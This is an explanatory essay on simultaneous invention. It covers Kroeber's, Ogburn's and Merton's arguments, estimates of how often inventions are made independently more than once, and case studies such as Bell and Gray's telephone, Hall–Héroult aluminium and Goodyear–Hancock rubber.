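# Simultaneous invention and what sets the timing of technology

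## What is the argument from simultaneous invention?

Simultaneous invention occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery at nearly the same time. Historians know of many cases. For about two centuries, writers have argued from them that an invention arrives when the knowledge, materials and tools it needs are in place, and that the particular person who makes it has little effect on the date.

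Two cases come up in nearly every discussion of simultaneous invention. In the later seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and areas under curves, and a long quarrel followed over who deserved the credit. The other case is natural selection, the theory that species change because individuals with useful variations leave more offspring. Charles Darwin had the idea in 1838 but did not publish it for twenty years. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber wrote in *The Superorganic* (1917) that Darwin published only because Alfred Russel Wallace, then in the Malay islands, had written a shorter statement of the same idea.

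### Terms and dates

A *multiple* is an invention or discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. A multiple with two makers is a doublet, and one with three is a triplet. A *singleton* is an invention that only one person or group ever made. A *prerequisite* is any knowledge, material, component, tool or instrument without which nobody could make the invention work. The *possible date* is when the last prerequisite became available. The *wait* is the time from then to the first working version. The *gap* is the time between the first and second independent inventors.

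Suppose the last part needed for a machine comes on the market in 1900, one inventor gets the machine running in 1905, and another does so independently in 1908. The wait between the part and the first working machine is five years, and the gap between the two inventions is three. Historians can often look up the gap, but the wait is harder to measure because someone must first decide what the prerequisites were. The argument from simultaneous invention relies heavily on short gaps as a sign of short waits.

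The dates also depend on what counts as making the invention. An idea on paper, a working device and a device in use are separate achievements, sometimes decades apart. Darwin thought of natural selection twenty years before Wallace, but both men's accounts were first published in 1858. For the calculus, the choice of date changes who came first. Kroeber used the publication dates, 1684 for Leibniz and 1687 for Newton. The sociologist William Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, used dates of unpublished work, 1671 for Newton and 1676 for Leibniz.

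The choice of which stage to date matters more for machines, because a machine can be sketched long before it can be built. Anyone could draw a flying machine before there was an engine light and powerful enough to lift one, and Ogburn singled out that engine as something the aeroplane depended on. A device can also work and go unused. Ogburn pointed out that the telegraph's electricity, coils, batteries and circuit were all familiar, and he thought its significance lay in putting the idea to social use. Economists go further and reserve the word "innovation" for commercialised invention, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). The first working version is the best marker for studying what prerequisites allow, because a sketch comes too early and use depends on markets and habits as well as engineering.

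### Kroeber, Ogburn and Merton

Kroeber was arguing against people who explained civilisation by heredity, above all Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, and Karl Pearson, its leading defender at the time. He agreed that mental ability is heritable and that some people are far abler than others from birth. But he argued that large groups have about the same average ability, and that this average cannot change quickly. The achievements of Athens changed enormously between 550 and 450 BC, but its people's heredity could not have changed nearly as much. He concluded that able people appear at a regular rate, and that what they invent depends on the civilisation around them. He wrote that a hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers would have contributed far less to science than "a dozen plodding mediocrities in the twentieth century".

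Kroeber cited multiples as evidence, including oxygen, the prediction of Neptune, the steamboat, anaesthetics, and the telephone, where a gap of hours between Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray decided the patent. He worked out the counterfactual most fully for Darwin. If Darwin had been born fifty years later, Kroeber argued, Wallace would have reached the idea first. If he had been born fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea, dropped it, or offered it to a world that ignored it. Kroeber was sure that if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin of an illness a few years later, others close behind would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time", but he did not name them. Wallace's example is only weak evidence that there were others.

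Gregor Mendel is a more awkward case for Kroeber. Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1865, and biologists made nothing of them until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak found the same principles within weeks of each other. Kroeber insisted that the discovery dates from 1900, "because it could have been discovered only then". That cannot be right if discovery means what Mendel did, since he had the idea, and the experiments to back it, thirty-five years earlier. The case does support Kroeber on when the idea came into use, because biologists in 1865 were not ready to use it.

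Ogburn argued more carefully. According to the memorial *William Fielding Ogburn*, he drew up a list of "great questions" at a fairly early age, and one was whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces. He and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of some 150 multiples for a 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", and he reprinted the list in *Social Change* after a chapter that gives the reasoning.

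Ogburn began the chapter by granting that inventors come from the upper end of the distribution of ability. They are abler than most of their contemporaries, but not necessarily abler than the ablest people of an earlier age, because the distribution may not have changed. If ability has stayed roughly level while the number of inventions has risen, something else must explain the rise. Ogburn's explanation was the stock of existing culture, meaning the tools, materials and knowledge that people already have. Nobody could build wheeled machines before the wheel, or a streetcar from the material culture of the last ice age. A bigger stock gives people more to invent with, so he compared its growth to compound interest. He cautioned that people lose some knowledge along the way and that a few inventions, such as the steam engine, lead to far more new ones than others do.

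People in earlier times wanted a stable food supply and a way to keep their babies alive at least as urgently as people do today, but need alone did not produce the inventions. Ogburn therefore corrected the proverb to "the existing culture is the mother of inventions".

A level distribution of ability and a growing stock can explain why people invented more in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, but not whether a given machine would have come five years later or fifty without a given person. Ogburn needed the multiples to address that question, and he was cautious about what they showed. He asked why nobody invented the aeroplane ten years earlier, and answered that no one can describe the conditions fully enough to fix the time, so people call the unknown remainder chance. He thought the steamboat was close to inevitable once there were boats and steam engines, but he did not think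 this of the wheel, which very probably had only one origin. He admitted that rolling logs and domesticated animals did not adequately explain why the wheel appeared where it did. He also accepted the anthropologist Franz Boas's point that pottery may have developed from basketry in Arizona without basketry being its only origin. An invention can therefore have more than one sufficient set of prerequisites, and it becomes possible when the first of those sets is complete.

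He thought a long list of singletons would prove little, because nobody has reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. That is fair, but it means that every multiple counts for the thesis and no singleton counts against it. A list therefore can't settle the matter without some idea of how many multiples to expect.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn about singletons. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Merton (1963) developed the thesis in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and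 an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because the question has arisen within the science itself. The requirement of attention is an important addition because the necessary knowledge and tools can exist without being used.

He also qualified the word "inevitable." Historians know which scientists independently made the same discovery, but they usually do not know how many others worked on the problem and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists are needed, or how competent they must be, to make a solution likely within a given number of years. If a funding agency cut the number of scientists working on a problem to avoid duplicated work, it could leave the discovery "anything but inevitable" for that period.

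Merton playfully applied the thesis to itself. Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times* were among those who had noticed multiples and stated the hypothesis, and he found its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. He called it a hypothesis "confirmed by its own history". This is weak confirmation, because rediscoveries spread over centuries show that an idea is easy to reach, but not that it had to arrive at a particular time.

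### The inference in steps

None of the three writers presents the argument in exactly the following order. The final step goes beyond what they say, though Kroeber's remark about Aristotle comes closest to it.

1. Independent inventors often arrive at the same thing at nearly the same time. Whether they do depends on how many inventions really have more than one maker, and on whether the paired inventors were independent and had made the same thing.
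2. So many coincidences need a common cause, something that acts on several inventors at once. The rival explanation is luck. With enough people at work on enough problems some will collide, and statistical models can estimate how often.
3. The common cause is the arrival of the prerequisites. It could instead be a shared demand, such as a military threat or a new market. The histories of radar, the jet engine and the integrated circuit test this, as do inventions that had to wait for precision, materials or instruments, and the inventions of peoples who had no contact with each other.
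4. The individual therefore hardly affects the date. If the first inventor had died young, the second would have delivered soon afterwards. The length of the gap between independent inventors is the main evidence.
5. More brilliance would therefore gain little time. To test this one has to ask how much of each wait a greater intelligence could have removed, and what limits AI systems that do research have met.

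The step from prerequisites to a conclusion about individual inventors is weaker than it looks. Prerequisites fix the earliest date at which anyone could succeed, but not the date at which someone does. The wait between those dates could be long even when two inventors succeed close together, for instance if new demand leads both to work on a problem that had been soluble for a generation.

The step from claims about individuals to claims about brilliance in general is weaker still. Without Darwin there would still have been Wallace, but that doesn't test the effect of adding a mind better than anyone then working on the problem. Many prerequisites are also inventions themselves, so the time saved on each adds up. If five inventions in a chain each waited six years for an inventor, a person or machine that cut every wait to one year would bring the last forward by twenty-five years.

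Merton himself rejected both the claim that geniuses are responsible for all basic advances and the claim that science could have done without them entirely. He argued that other people would eventually have made all of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them, of varying talent. His evidence was that undoubted geniuses had each taken part in many multiples. On this view, even if every one of a genius's discoveries was replaceable, it does not follow that more ability would gain nothing.

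### The case for the exceptional individual

The opposite view starts from the inequality of talent. Galton and Pearson, as Kroeber reports them, held that mental ability is inherited and that heredity is the main force behind civilisation. On this view, a gifted few make the discoveries, and a nation with more of them will advance further. Multiples are compatible with this, since an age that produced both Newton and Leibniz had two exceptional people in it. Stronger evidence for the view comes from cases where nobody else kept pace, such as Mendel's. Kroeber half conceded the point when he explained why biologists could read Mendel's paper and see nothing in it. They lacked, he wrote, "the transcendent superiority of the occasional individual to see issues that lie ahead". That accepts that such individuals exist, which is most of what believers in great inventors claim.

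Kroeber's fellow anthropologists objected on different grounds. According to Savage Minds' *Responses to the Superorganic* (2013), Alexander Goldenweiser replied that innovators inevitably put something of their individuality into civilisation, so culture cannot be immune to causes outside it. He also suspected that individuals seem powerless in the societies anthropologists study because nobody has recorded their lives in detail. Edward Sapir, in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, denied that anyone can draw a sharp and lasting line between individual and social acts. He argued that historians call some acts social because they have picked them out as important, and that this choice depends on the historian's philosophy.

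These replies are more about what an inventor contributes than about when an invention appears. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus within a few years of each other but used different notations, and most students today learn Leibniz's.

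## How often are inventions made independently more than once?

Calculus, natural selection and the telephone are famous partly because two people arrived at each of them at about the same time, so they are a poor guide to how often that happens. The rate is the number of inventions made independently more than once divided by the number of all inventions in the pool they came from, but most writers on the subject have counted only the repeated inventions.

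### Lists of examples

The law professor Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, puts the number of entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list at 148. Even if all of them are sound, the share of inventions made independently more than once can't be calculated from the list, because Ogburn and Thomas did not count the pool of inventions the entries came from. The 148 would be about three-quarters of a pool of 200 but only about one in 700 of a pool of 100,000.

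Longer lists have the same problem. Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber closely studied 264 multiples (some later accounts say 261, but 264 is the number in his 1963 paper), taken from what Merton called a "multitude". He gave no count of the inventions that had only one maker. The psychologist Dean Simonton merged Ogburn and Thomas's list with others and reached 1,546 cases, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010). That is ten times as many entries as in 1922, but without the total number of inventions, the list still can't show how often inventions are made more than once.

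Some multiples also get onto lists more easily than others. Merton and Barber's list includes 36 from before 1700, and 92% of those led to strenuous fights over who had been first. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that the share fell perhaps because scientists had grown more aware that, with so many people at work, someone else was likely to reach the same result. But the early share may also be high because historians learn of early multiples through the quarrels, which left letters and pamphlets. Two seventeenth-century scholars who found the same thing and never heard of each other would have left much less evidence, and nobody knows how many such pairs there were.

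Lemley drew a much stronger conclusion from the lists than they can support. He wrote that singletons are "extraordinarily rare" and that the overwhelming majority of inventions come from people working independently at roughly the same time. He applied this claim to "pioneering" inventions too, which he defined as those that create a new market, open opportunities in several existing ones, or make an existing market's technology obsolete. He supported it by going through the well-known stories, starting with the steam engine, the steamboat and the cotton gin.

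Some of these case histories are good evidence about the particular invention. For the steamboat, he cites a history that names eight developers, including Robert Fulton, and notes that American states had granted steamboat patents to different claimants before the Constitution moved patents to the federal government. But he chose these cases, and several were already notorious for their disputes.

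Lemley also cites his research with Christopher Cotropia, which found that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are brought against independent inventors rather than copiers. This is good evidence that defendants in patent lawsuits have seldom copied. It is weak evidence about how many inventions have a second inventor, because most patents never reach a court and a company can infringe a broadly worded patent without having made the same thing as its owner.

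### A count of important inventions

One way to avoid the problem is to choose the inventions first, by a rule that ignores how many inventors each had, and then look for rival inventors of each one. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, did this for major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is meant to include only those with a profound, global and lasting effect. He kept the ones from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all, because earlier efforts are poorly documented and historians may not yet have caught up with later ones.

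He then counted three kinds of parallel effort. The loosest is a description, in which someone else set out the same basic idea with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 on an idea similar to the transistor, which Bell Labs went to patent in 1948. Lilienfeld's patent counts, but a remark that a solid-state amplifier would be useful would not. The second kind is a serious attempt to make the thing on a plausible principle, even if it failed. Wilhelm Ostwald, for instance, tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did successfully. In the strictest category, two or more people got a version working or came close, as Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan did with the light bulb.

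Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel effort of some kind, including 72 (38%) with parallel successes or near-successes. For the other 33, the only rivals Potter found had described the invention or had tried and fallen short. He found no rival for the remaining 85.

The 38% is the more useful figure for an argument about timing. Lilienfeld had the idea for a transistor but almost certainly could not have built a working one, because the materials of his day were not good enough. His patent is evidence that the idea was easy to have, which is Potter's main conclusion about inventions in general, but it is not evidence of how quickly somebody would build a transistor once the materials existed.

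Even the 38% depends on many judgement calls. Potter was unsure whether Elisha Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or a mere description, though nearly every writer on the subject mentions Gray and Bell. He left out plain copying, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock worked out from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Otherwise he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. He has published the whole list with his classifications, so others can check them.

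Errors are possible in both directions. Historians search hard for the forerunners of famous inventions, so these are more likely to have known rivals than obscure inventions that had just as many. But some of the 85 apparent singletons may have had rivals who left no trace.

Lemley, following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, expected simultaneous invention to become more common as more people gained access to the same knowledge. Potter saw no clear trend between 1800 and 1970, except that parallel successes may have become less common in the twentieth century. But his sample has only about eleven inventions per decade, so he could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall. If the true rate were always 38%, chance alone would often put a decade at a quarter or a half. Potter also found little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions, but small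 numbers limit that comparison too.

### Counts of ordinary papers and patents

Most papers and patents are far less important than the transistor. Several researchers have tried to count independent repeats among them, and Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews their work.

The oldest study is a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. As Clancy reports it, 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology answered, and 63% said they had been scooped, meaning that someone else had beaten them to a result, at least once in their careers. Asked about their current work, 1.2% said they had already been scooped. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, so he doubles this to get a chance of about 2.5% over a whole project.

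The 63% and the 2.5% are consistent because a career contains many projects. A scientist who had done forty projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being scooped, would have a 64% chance of having been scooped at least once.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins by passing X-rays through crystals of them. When a team has a model that fits its data well, it deposits the model in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the team publishes. Nearly every team does this, so Hill and Stein could see almost all the finished work in the field, including cases where two teams had worked on closely related proteins before either published. From 1999 to 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery in this sense. This is the most convincing of the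 rates for ordinary work, because the archive is close to a full census and does not depend on anyone's memory.

Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine, which applies ideas from evolution to health. They counted words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011, had not appeared in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, and turned up again in a later year. Of these 3,488 words, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. A shared new word is a rough sign that two groups separately saw that an idea from another field was useful. Clancy thinks the figure is too high, because one author can publish two papers with the same word in a year, and he takes 2% to 3% as a plausible rate for science.

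Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, reasoning that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. The papers in a pair tend to have similar text and to come out close together, often back to back in the same journal issue, so the method seems to pick up real co-discoveries.

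Bikard's pairs are useful for studying what co-discoveries are like but not for estimating how common they are, because the share of papers that could have qualified is unknown. Dividing 10,927 by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives about 0.04%, but most of those papers could never have qualified. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and at least three papers that cite both must have their full text available. If one paper in a hundred met these conditions, the rate would be about 3.7%, not well below 3% as Clancy argues. If one in ten did, it would be about 0.4%.

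Patent data provide both the lowest estimate and one of the higher ones. Until 2013 the United States granted a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy counts every one as a simultaneous invention, which is generous, because the office found no interference in 3.5% of them and the parties settled in others. He divides the total by the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012 and gets 0.02%. Potter quotes this as a yearly rate, but it is a share of applications over the whole period.

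Clancy gets the higher figure from patent rejections. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had cited about 14% of them to reject a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty. Many of these rejections do not indicate reinvention, because applicants often claim too much and then narrow their claims. Clancy therefore uses Frakes and Wasserman's finding that 56% of applications were rejected for lack of novelty at some point and 32% never became patents. If every one of those failures were due to lack of novelty, 57% of the applications rejected on that ground (32 out of 56) would have failed for that reason. Taking 57% of 14% gives an upper limit of 8% for the share of patented inventions that later inventors reinvented over the decade.

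Clancy does not put much weight on the 8%. It leaves out people who searched the patents, found their idea there and gave up, and it includes people who knew of the earlier patent and tried to get a variation past the examiner. Some evidence on how many applicants could not have known of an earlier application comes from a change in 2000, when the patent office began publishing most applications after eighteen months instead of waiting until it granted them. Lück and colleagues found that this cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5% to 15%.

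### Why the rates differ so much

The table sets the estimates side by side, with what each researcher counted as a repeat.

| Source | Pool | What counted as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Another plausible description, attempt or success | 55% |
| Potter | The same inventions | Another success or near-success | 38% |
| Clancy, from patent rejections | 1.4 million US patents | A later application that failed for lack of novelty, within about ten years | At most 8% |
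| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words | Another paper that introduced the word in the same year | 5.6% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Another team's work on a closely related protein | 2.9% |
| Hagstrom, adjusted by Clancy | Research projects in 1966 | Someone else reached the result first | About 2.5% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million US patent applications | An interference decision | 0.02% |

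The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest. What the researcher counts must matter a great deal, because the two patent figures come from the same office in overlapping years and mostly concern ordinary inventions, yet one is up to 400 times the other. An interference needed two applicants with competing claims to the same invention at about the same time, while a rejection for lack of novelty needs only one examiner who spots an overlap with something older. Importance may also explain some of the gap, since Potter's inventions changed the world and most patented inventions do not.

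How often an invention counts as having been made independently also depends on how broadly it is described. Lemley points out that Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a lamp that Sawyer and Man had already developed. The incandescent lamp has many more inventors than the bamboo filament. Lists of historic inventions tend to use broad categories like the lamp, while patent claims are more often as narrow as the filament. Similarly, Potter mentions Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval together under the steam turbine, although they built different types.

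People who learn that a problem has been solved usually stop working on it or never start, so the counts miss them. Merton used the chemist Henry Cavendish to show what can happen when people don't know. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. The Protein Data Bank contains finished structures, so a team that heard about a rival and gave up halfway would not appear in Hill and Stein's 2.9%. Potter did count unfinished attempts, which is one reason his 55% is so much higher. The rates for papers and patents therefore underestimate, by an unknown amount, how many people would have succeeded if they had not heard about someone else's work.

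### Important problems attract more rivals

Importance still accounts for part of the variation. Potter thinks big problems attract many people, who work with the same materials and techniques and so arrive at similar answers. More than thirty people or groups tried to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. Rust was expensive, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

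Hill and Stein tested the idea on proteins. Papers on protein structures that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for papers on structures that a single team had solved. A race between two teams might itself attract attention, so Hill and Stein also used a statistical model to predict each structure's citations from what scientists could have known before starting, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether humans have it. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more groups working on them. In their main data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster.

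Other, weaker evidence points the same way. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was cited more were more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a result, even after controlling for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to reject later applications on the basis of valuable patents, as measured by citations, renewals and litigation. But this may be because examiners know valuable patents better.

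Importance could plausibly explain why the duplication rate is about 3% for proteins and 38% for Potter's inventions. The difference is thirteenfold, and the number of submissions varies far more than that between the median protein and the most popular ones. But evidence from proteins may not apply to machines, and nobody has measured how duplication rises with importance across inventions in general. Potter says this would be hard to measure because hardly anyone writes the history of minor inventions.

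If multiples are common mainly where many people are trying, their frequency partly reflects how many people are trying. That fits Merton's condition that enough investigators must turn their attention to a problem. It also limits the argument from simultaneous invention, because where only one person was working on a problem, losing that person could have delayed the result much longer.

Clancy argues that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them at the time. Mendel's experiments on heredity are an example. Potter is less worried. His list includes both inventions people knew they needed, like the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose importance they saw only later, like electrical induction, and the overall rate of independent invention is still high. The American physicist Joseph Henry and Michael Faraday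 discovered induction independently, and Merton mentions Henry's disappointment when Faraday got the credit. But Potter did not separate the two groups, and he admits that until someone does, his list is only weak evidence against Clancy. The rate for the unexpected discoveries alone could be much lower than 55%, with the widely wanted inventions raising the average.

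## Were the paired inventors really independent, and was it the same invention?

Ogburn and Thomas compiled their list from histories of science and engineering, and where the histories disagreed they followed the usual account. Potter relied on historians too, so both lists repeat any mistakes the historians made. Critics have suspected that some pairs look like the same invention only because the description is loose. For example, "flying machine" covers both an unmanned model and an aeroplane with a pilot. They have also suspected that in other pairs, one inventor knew about the other's work and may have depended on it.

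Two devices don't have to be identical to be evidence about timing. If Swan's lamp would have lit people's houses without Edison, then losing Edison would have delayed electric lighting only a little, even though the two lamps differed. Dependence is a more serious problem, because an inventor who worked from a rival's sample is no evidence of what would have happened without the rival.

### Entries in Ogburn's list

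Ogburn admitted most of the problems in a footnote. He wrote that many origins were in dispute, and that the most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. He left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things, and he put "claimed by" before the names in twelve entries. But he kept the principle of hydrostatics, which he credited to Archimedes and Simon Stevin (1608). They lived about eighteen centuries apart, so the pair isn't evidence that the discovery was due at any particular time.

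His entry for the telescope lists nine names, dated from 1558 to 1609. Two of the earliest claimants, Giambattista della Porta and Leonard Digges, wrote about seeing distant things through lenses, but neither left good evidence of a working instrument. Galileo, the latest, wrote that he built his telescope after hearing about a Dutch one. "Johannides" is probably the Latin form of Janssen, another name on the list, and Janssen's claim depends on testimony from decades later. The best remaining pair is Hans Lippershey and Jacob Metius, who applied to the Dutch government for patents within weeks of each other in 1608. Metius already knew about Lippershey's instrument when he applied, though he said he had been working on his own for two years.

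The flying machine is a weaker example. Ogburn's dates for the Wright brothers end in 1901, two years before they flew a powered aeroplane. The other inventor he names, Samuel Langley, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896, but his full-size machine crashed on both its launches in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Langley's work is good evidence that other capable people were trying, but not that one of them would have succeeded soon afterwards. The two efforts weren't entirely separate either, because the Wrights had begun by asking the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley ran, for reading material on flight.

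For printing, Ogburn paired Johannes Gutenberg with Laurens Coster of Haarlem. No surviving book names Coster as its printer, and his story first appeared in print in the sixteenth century, more than a hundred years after the supposed event. In the best-known version, a workman stole Coster's type and ended up in Mainz, the city where Gutenberg printed. Gutenberg's printing may have come from Coster's if the story is true, and Coster was no rival if it is false.

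Aluminium is a much stronger case. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France each found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and separate out the metal with an electric current. Neither seems to have known about the other. They used the same method, which the industry still calls the Hall–Héroult process. Ogburn's entry includes a third name, Cowles, which should be dropped because the two Cowles brothers heated the ore with carbon in an electric furnace and got alloys instead of the pure metal.

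### Bell and Gray

The telephone is harder to judge, partly because Bell and Gray both began by trying to make something else. In 1872 Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, adopted a system that could send two messages at once over one wire. Bell and Gray each saw that they could make a fortune by sending more, and each planned to give every message its own musical tone. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell 1981) describes their very different backgrounds. Gray was a professional inventor whose company made telegraph equipment. His work with tones began in early 1874, when his nephew was giving himself electric shocks at a zinc bathtub and the tub hummed at the same pitch as a vibrating reed in the circuit. Bell taught deaf people to speak, knew the science of sound, and had almost no mechanical skill.

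Bell and Gray knew about each other early on. Gray demonstrated his equipment to telegraph experts in May 1874, and when Bell heard of Gray's work he sped up his own. In 1875 their patent applications for sending several messages at once conflicted, and each man suspected the other of spying. By that October Gray also knew that Bell was working on transmitting speech, which Gray told his attorney had "no commercial value at present".

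Even so, they came to the idea of sending speech by different routes. On 1 July 1875 Bell and his assistant shouted into a diaphragm that moved a steel reed near an electromagnet, and a matching instrument at the other end reproduced vocal sounds, though not words. Later that year Gray saw two boys playing with tin cans joined by a string, and worked out an electrical equivalent. The speaker's voice would shake a diaphragm attached to a rod, which would move up and down in a liquid that resisted electricity, making the current rise and fall with the sound. He knew the liquid would work because his old company had sold devices that controlled current in the same way.

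On 14 February 1876 both men's papers reached the patent office in Washington. Gray's was a caveat, a formal notice of an unfinished invention, and it dealt only with the telephone. In the text, which Michael Gorman has reproduced online as *Exhibit 2: Gray Caveat*, Gray said his aim was to let people far apart hold "actual conversations", and he described the diaphragm, rod and liquid.

Bell's filing was a full patent application titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". Most of it concerns sending many signals at once by a current that varies smoothly instead of switching on and off. The fifth and last claim covers sending "vocal or other sounds" by giving the current the same form as the vibrations of the air. Bell preferred to use an electromagnet and reed. He gave the liquid method only a few lines, and his example, mercury, was a mistake because it conducts too well.

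Historians disagree about whether Bell's application or Gray's caveat reached the patent office first. Hounshell has Bell's arriving a few hours earlier, and the patent office ruled the same way. But according to Hearing Health Matters' *The Graying of Bell's Telephone Patent*, which follows a history by Edward Evenson, both arrived by hand before noon, and the clerk normally recorded hand-delivered papers last, at the end of the day. The register may therefore not show the order of arrival. The order mattered because the commissioner refused Gray an interference on the ground that his caveat came later on the same day. Gray could still have forced one by promptly filing a full application, but his attorney advised against it, his backer wanted him to concentrate on the telegraph, and he dropped the matter.

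The more serious doubt about independence is whether Bell took the idea of a liquid transmitter from Gray. The Telephone Museum reports that Bell visited the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, on 26 February. Wilber told him that Gray's caveat showed a liquid transmitter, and asked for proof that Bell had thought of the idea himself. Bell pointed to an earlier application in which he had used mercury in a circuit breaker, and Wilber accepted this. On 9 March, Bell sketched a liquid transmitter much like Gray's, and he sent his first intelligible speech through an instrument of that kind. In a letter to Gray a year later, he admitted he had known that the caveat had to do with a wire vibrating in water.

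Bell may well have owed his first successful experiment partly to Gray, but the electromagnetic instrument of July 1875 was Bell's own. Hounshell points out that the first commercial telephones of 1877 were little more than improved versions of it.

Neither Bell nor Gray had sent an understandable sentence by 14 February, and about 600 lawsuits followed, by the count of the Telecommunications History Group. Opponents accused Bell of adding the lines on variable resistance, which he had written in the margin of his application, after seeing Gray's caveat. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the charge in 1888. The majority accepted that Bell had not yet transmitted clear speech when he applied, but held that a skilled mechanic could have built a working instrument from his description. Three justices dissented in favour of Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic. Relying on more than seventy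 witnesses, they thought he had sent speech over a wire as early as 1869. The majority did not believe that he had done it before Bell.

The case also offers a good test of whether two inventions are the same. One of the companies Bell's side sued had named fifteen people as earlier inventors of the telephone, including Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster who built a device he called a telephone in 1861. The majority asked whether Reis himself had found out how to treat the current so that his apparatus would carry speech, and held that it didn't matter whether someone could now make it do so. They thought he had not found out how. By that standard Gray does much better than Reis, because his caveat describes a current that varies continuously with the voice, which is the principle Bell patented.

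Gray is therefore good evidence that somebody else would have had the idea by 1876, but weaker evidence that they would have had telephones on sale by 1877. In June 1876, after watching Bell demonstrate the telephone, Gray still thought its commercial value would be limited.

### Vulcanised rubber

Ogburn's list rightly omits vulcanised rubber, because its two inventors did not work independently. Raw rubber turns sticky in heat and brittle in cold, and around 1839 Charles Goodyear found that heating it with sulphur fixed both faults. Samples of his improved rubber reached England in 1842, where Thomas Hancock, who had been in the rubber trade for two decades, examined them. Hancock then experimented until he could produce the same effect, and applied for an English patent in late 1843, weeks before Goodyear did.

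Hancock learned from the samples that the problem had a solution, and probably that sulphur was part of it, so the very short gap between the dates makes this doublet look more independent than it was. He denied having had the samples analysed, and he still needed skill to find a process that worked. Gray had no such help. He knew that Bell was trying to transmit speech, but Bell had not yet succeeded and Gray had no instrument of Bell's to examine.

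### The critics and their opponents

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that writers on multiples had confused a type of invention with the individual inventions that belong to it. The objection is fair for Ogburn's flying machine. It is weaker when a device can do its job in only a few ways, which Lemley argues is often the case because inventors have to work within the laws of physics and chemistry. The Supreme Court, for example, allowed that electricity might not be able to carry speech except by the method Bell had found. If so, anyone who invented a working telephone had to use the same principle, however broadly or narrowly historians describe it.

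John Howells and Ron Katznelson criticised Lemley's cases in 2011, arguing that his account of the history was unreliable and that the rivals he named had often not made the same thing as the famous inventor. Lemley's view that inventions come in small steps partly answers them. He thinks that after the twelfth step, someone is likely to take the thirteenth. This makes the famous inventor's contribution smaller, but it doesn't show that two people took the same step, which requires the kind of detail that survives for Hall and Héroult.

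The sociologist Susan Cozzens raised a different problem, using the 1973 discovery of the brain receptors that opiates bind to. Several laboratories had a claim, and she argued that scientists decide afterwards whether such claims amount to one discovery, while settling who deserves the credit. Michaël Bikard, who collected the pairs of co-cited papers, largely agrees, and in INSEAD Knowledge he calls credit for a new idea a "social construct". But he adds that a list of pairs is not enough, and he defined four measures of how similar the papers in each pair are. Agreement about credit alone is a poor guide to whether two teams made the same discovery, but a researcher can check it against what the teams wrote.

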